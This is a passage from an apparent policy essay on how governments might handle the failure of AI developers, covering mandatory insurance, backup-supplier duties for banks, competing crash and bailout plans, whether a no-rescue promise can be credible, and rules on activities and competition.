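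Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which the insured developers would own together. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, and a single insurer would have no need to. A mutual would also have more reason than any one developer to pay for safety research that helps all its members, because a developer acting alone bears the full cost of research that its rivals can use. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since the risk would then stay inside the company.

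The accident example, in which a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $3 trillion of damage, shows the limits of insurance. An insurer that covers $20 billion of the damage, roughly the commercial maximum, expects to lose $200 million a year. It would insist on a precaution that cost $100 million a year and prevented the accident. But it would have no financial reason to insist on the $5 billion precaution, although society would gain from it.

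Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure what companies cannot and charge premiums based on risk. If the chance of an accident were 1 percent a year, a fair premium for the other $2,980 billion would be $29.8 billion a year, so the developer would buy the $5 billion precaution to avoid paying it. But if the true chance were 0.1 percent, the fair premium would be only $2.98 billion, and the precaution would cost more than it saved. Nobody can yet estimate the risk precisely enough to know which premium is right.

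Insurance also creates moral hazard. Insurers respond with inspections and deductibles, but some have settled for superficial checks instead. And a mutual insurer with few members cannot spread a large loss widely.

The duty to insure could apply to anyone who develops a model with certain dangerous abilities, much as every driver needs car insurance. It would then cover a dangerous developer with no customers, which a test of systemic importance would miss.

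### Backup duties for customers

British banks and insurers must already identify their important services, decide how long each could stop without intolerable harm, and show that they can stay within that limit during a severe disruption. Shelby points out that these rules cover services that depend on AI. A bank that uses a model to screen payments must therefore plan for losing the model, whether or not the Treasury has designated the developer.

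He would add a limit for wrong answers, because a model can fail without stopping. Suppose a lender starts serving a new kind of customer, and its model misjudges many applicants. The model still answers every request on time, so monitoring that only detects outages shows no problem. The lender should decide in advance how many mistakes will trigger a switch to its fallback, and it should rehearse the switch.

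A duty to keep a second supplier would go further. A bank might have to hold a contract with another developer and regularly run its critical tasks on that developer's model. This could help in all three kinds of failure, since the bank could switch if the first developer went bankrupt, had an outage or withdrew a dangerous model.

But a contract doesn't create spare chips. In the earlier example, the largest of three developers handles 40 percent of all requests. Its rivals could take over its whole share only if they normally left 40 percent of their capacity idle, which would be very expensive. If only 15 percent of its requests were critical, however, those would make up 6 percent of all requests, and the rivals already have room for almost 7 percent. A duty limited to critical tasks would therefore be much cheaper, provided that those tasks took priority in an emergency.

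Such rules don't require a list of important developers, but they do need an authority that can see whether many banks have chosen the same backup, or whether two developers rely on the same cloud company. Financial rules also don't cover hospitals or power companies, which would need their own rules.

### Three plans for a crash

Three recent plans address a possible collapse in AI investment. All three reject a conventional bailout, but they differ on what should happen to the failed companies.

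In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer argues for letting failing AI companies go bankrupt. He says companies seeking a rescue usually claim either that they are too important to lose or that they deserve help because their trouble is temporary or someone else's fault. He finds both arguments unconvincing for AI companies, which in his view inflated the boom with exaggerated promises.

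Scherer's best argument is that a court can reorganise a technology company while it keeps operating, because it holds no deposits. A large bank cannot easily go through a long bankruptcy, which would freeze other people's deposits. Like Leicht, Scherer also points out that OpenAI has few employees, about 4,000 when he wrote, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008. He would spend public money on workers, pensioners and electricity customers, whose power companies have borrowed heavily to supply data centres.

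Scherer's argument is persuasive about insolvency but less so about interruptions. Bankruptcy protects a company from its creditors, but without preparation it doesn't ensure that a hospital can keep using the company's model. Scherer also wrote in the first half of 2026 that generative AI had shown little economic value, a claim that Anthropic's revenue has since made much harder to maintain. This both helps and weakens his case, because a developer with a valuable service is easier to reorganise, but its customers would suffer more if the service stopped.

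Scherer would also stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he describes such takeovers as hidden bailouts, because officials suspend the normal competition rules to save a failing company. His example is the American airline mergers that followed the industry's 2001 bailout. Blocking takeovers would protect competition, but it would leave fewer buyers who could keep a failed developer's service running.

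In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) urges Congress to prepare reforms now because it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act in a hurry after the last financial crisis. One proposal is to build a public cloud from bankrupt data centres. Small cloud companies, and companies that exist only to own one data centre, might have to sell their buildings and chips at very low prices. National laboratories and state governments could buy them and offer researchers cheap computing, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, an existing federal pilot programme.

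The public cloud would save useful equipment, but a bank that had lost its AI model could not replace it with an empty data centre. Scherer notes that AI chips last less than a decade, so the government would also have to keep buying new ones.

Public purchases could also become a disguised rescue of lenders. Suppose lenders are owed $10 billion on a data centre that other buyers value at $4 billion. If the government pays $7 billion, the lenders get $3 billion more than other buyers would have paid. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to drive up prices, but lenders would still have less reason to be careful if they expected the government to buy after every crash.

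New Consensus proposes turning designated technology companies that fail into public institutions. A council would designate the companies by much the same test as Werbach and Zaring's. A failed developer would become a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a failed cloud company would become a public computing utility. Shareholders would lose everything, and executives would have to repay bonuses from the previous five years.

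The government would count only physical assets, at their current resale value, and intellectual property that had already earned money. It would pay nothing for reputation or hoped-for growth. The industry would fund the system in advance through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and through premiums that rose with each company's risk.

The plan would wipe out shareholders but could protect lenders, because the government would take over a failed company's senior debt, which has first claim on repayment. In the example of the two projects, the owners already got nothing when the risky project failed, so wiping them out wouldn't change their choice. Lenders who expected full repayment would again charge too little interest to deter the firm from that project. The industry, rather than taxpayers, would pay for the rescue, but lenders would still have no reason to be careful.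 Premiums that matched each company's risk could correct this, if officials could set them accurately.

If the government took over a developer that rents its computers, it would also have to pay the developer's cloud bills. The plan's figures for banks also need checking, because New Consensus expects a 0.05 percent charge on the largest banks' deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. That would require at least $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

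### Can a government promise not to rescue anyone?

*The AI bubble could burst*, a newspaper article by Scherer and a co-author, urges regulators to commit to no AI bailouts. Schiff and other Democrats in Congress want a similar promise. New Consensus calls "no bailout" a myth, because officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors in 2023 despite years of promises to end rescues.

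A law would be stronger than a statement, but a later Congress could repeal it, and quickly. Less than three weeks after Lehman failed, Congress authorised $700 billion for troubled financial firms. A government will be tempted to rescue a company when:

damage from the failure > cost of the rescue + cost of breaking the promise

Suppose a developer's failure would do $300 billion of damage, a rescue would cost $100 billion, and breaking a promise not to rescue the company would cost the equivalent of $50 billion in lost trust and future risk-taking. The government would rescue the company, because the total cost of $150 billion is less than the damage. If a law raised the cost of breaking the promise to $120 billion, the total would be $220 billion, and the government would still choose a rescue. If drills, a living will and backup suppliers instead cut the damage to $120 billion, letting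 the company fail would cost less than rescuing it, even without the law.

Lenders can make the same calculation, so a promise is only as believable as the preparations behind it. They also know that officials tend to fear the worst in a panic, so even a well-drafted living will won't convince them if they think the government would be afraid to use it.

A no-bailout law could still help by forcing Congress to vote on a rescue in public. But if the law banned even a few weeks of payments for computing, the government might have to choose between cutting off hospitals and repealing the whole law. A narrower law could allow short government loans to keep essential services running, repaid before other debts, while banning payments to shareholders and existing lenders. Suppliers would benefit a little from those loans, so the law would need to set a firm time limit on them.

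Contracts could make a government's promise not to rescue bondholders more credible. A developer could issue bonds that automatically turn into shares when its cash falls below a set level. Bondholders would then take losses without any official having to impose them, and a government that wanted to protect bondholders would have to compensate them openly.

A law could not easily ban every form of government help, though. A government that wanted to save a developer could approve a merger, limit the developer's liability or buy more of its services.

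### Rules for activities and competition

Some of the danger comes from practices that governments could restrict without designating any developer. Ramzanali proposes making companies disclose how they finance data centres, including debts they keep off their balance sheets. Financial regulators could also limit how much any bank or insurer lends against one developer's promises. These rules would make insolvency less likely to spread, and would apply to small lenders as well as large ones.

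Ramzanali would also ban suppliers from investing in developers that buy from them, if such deals helped cause a crash. Suppose a cloud company owns a $50 billion stake in a developer that also pays it $30 billion a year. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both the stake and the income. The ban would prevent the loss of the stake but not the loss of income. The ban could also do harm if developers replaced their suppliers' investment with loans, because they would have less shareholder money to absorb losses.

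A broader proposal is modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary American banks from investment banks. It would bar companies that develop AI models from owning data centres or making chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to sell its cloud business, and OpenAI would have to leave its data centre ventures. Cloud companies would then have less reason to favour their own models or to subsidise a developer they partly owned.

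Developers would still depend on those suppliers after separation. Anthropic already rents nearly all its computing power, and it still owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft very large sums. If Google were forced to sell its data centres, it would have to sign similar contracts.

Rules that make switching easier would reduce dependence more directly. Ramzanali suggests requiring developers to treat customers equally and make their models work with other companies' products. Werbach and Zaring also think a regulator could worry less about a supplier whose customers have compatible alternatives. If enough customers could switch in practice, a developer might stop being systemically important, which would be better than supervising it indefinitely.

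But competition policy is slow. The US government brought a case against IBM in 1969 and dropped it 13 years later. Competition can also make models less safe. Trout considers the race for market share a major reason why developers neglect safety research. And competing developers may still depend on the same chip factories in Taiwan.

Activity rules can miss a danger that builds up across a whole company. Ten banks could each lend a developer $10 billion and stay within their limits, while the developer borrowed far more than it could repay. AIG's supervisors missed a similar danger before 2008. Neither activity rules nor competition policy would determine who runs a developer's models immediately after it fails, or who pays for the computers.
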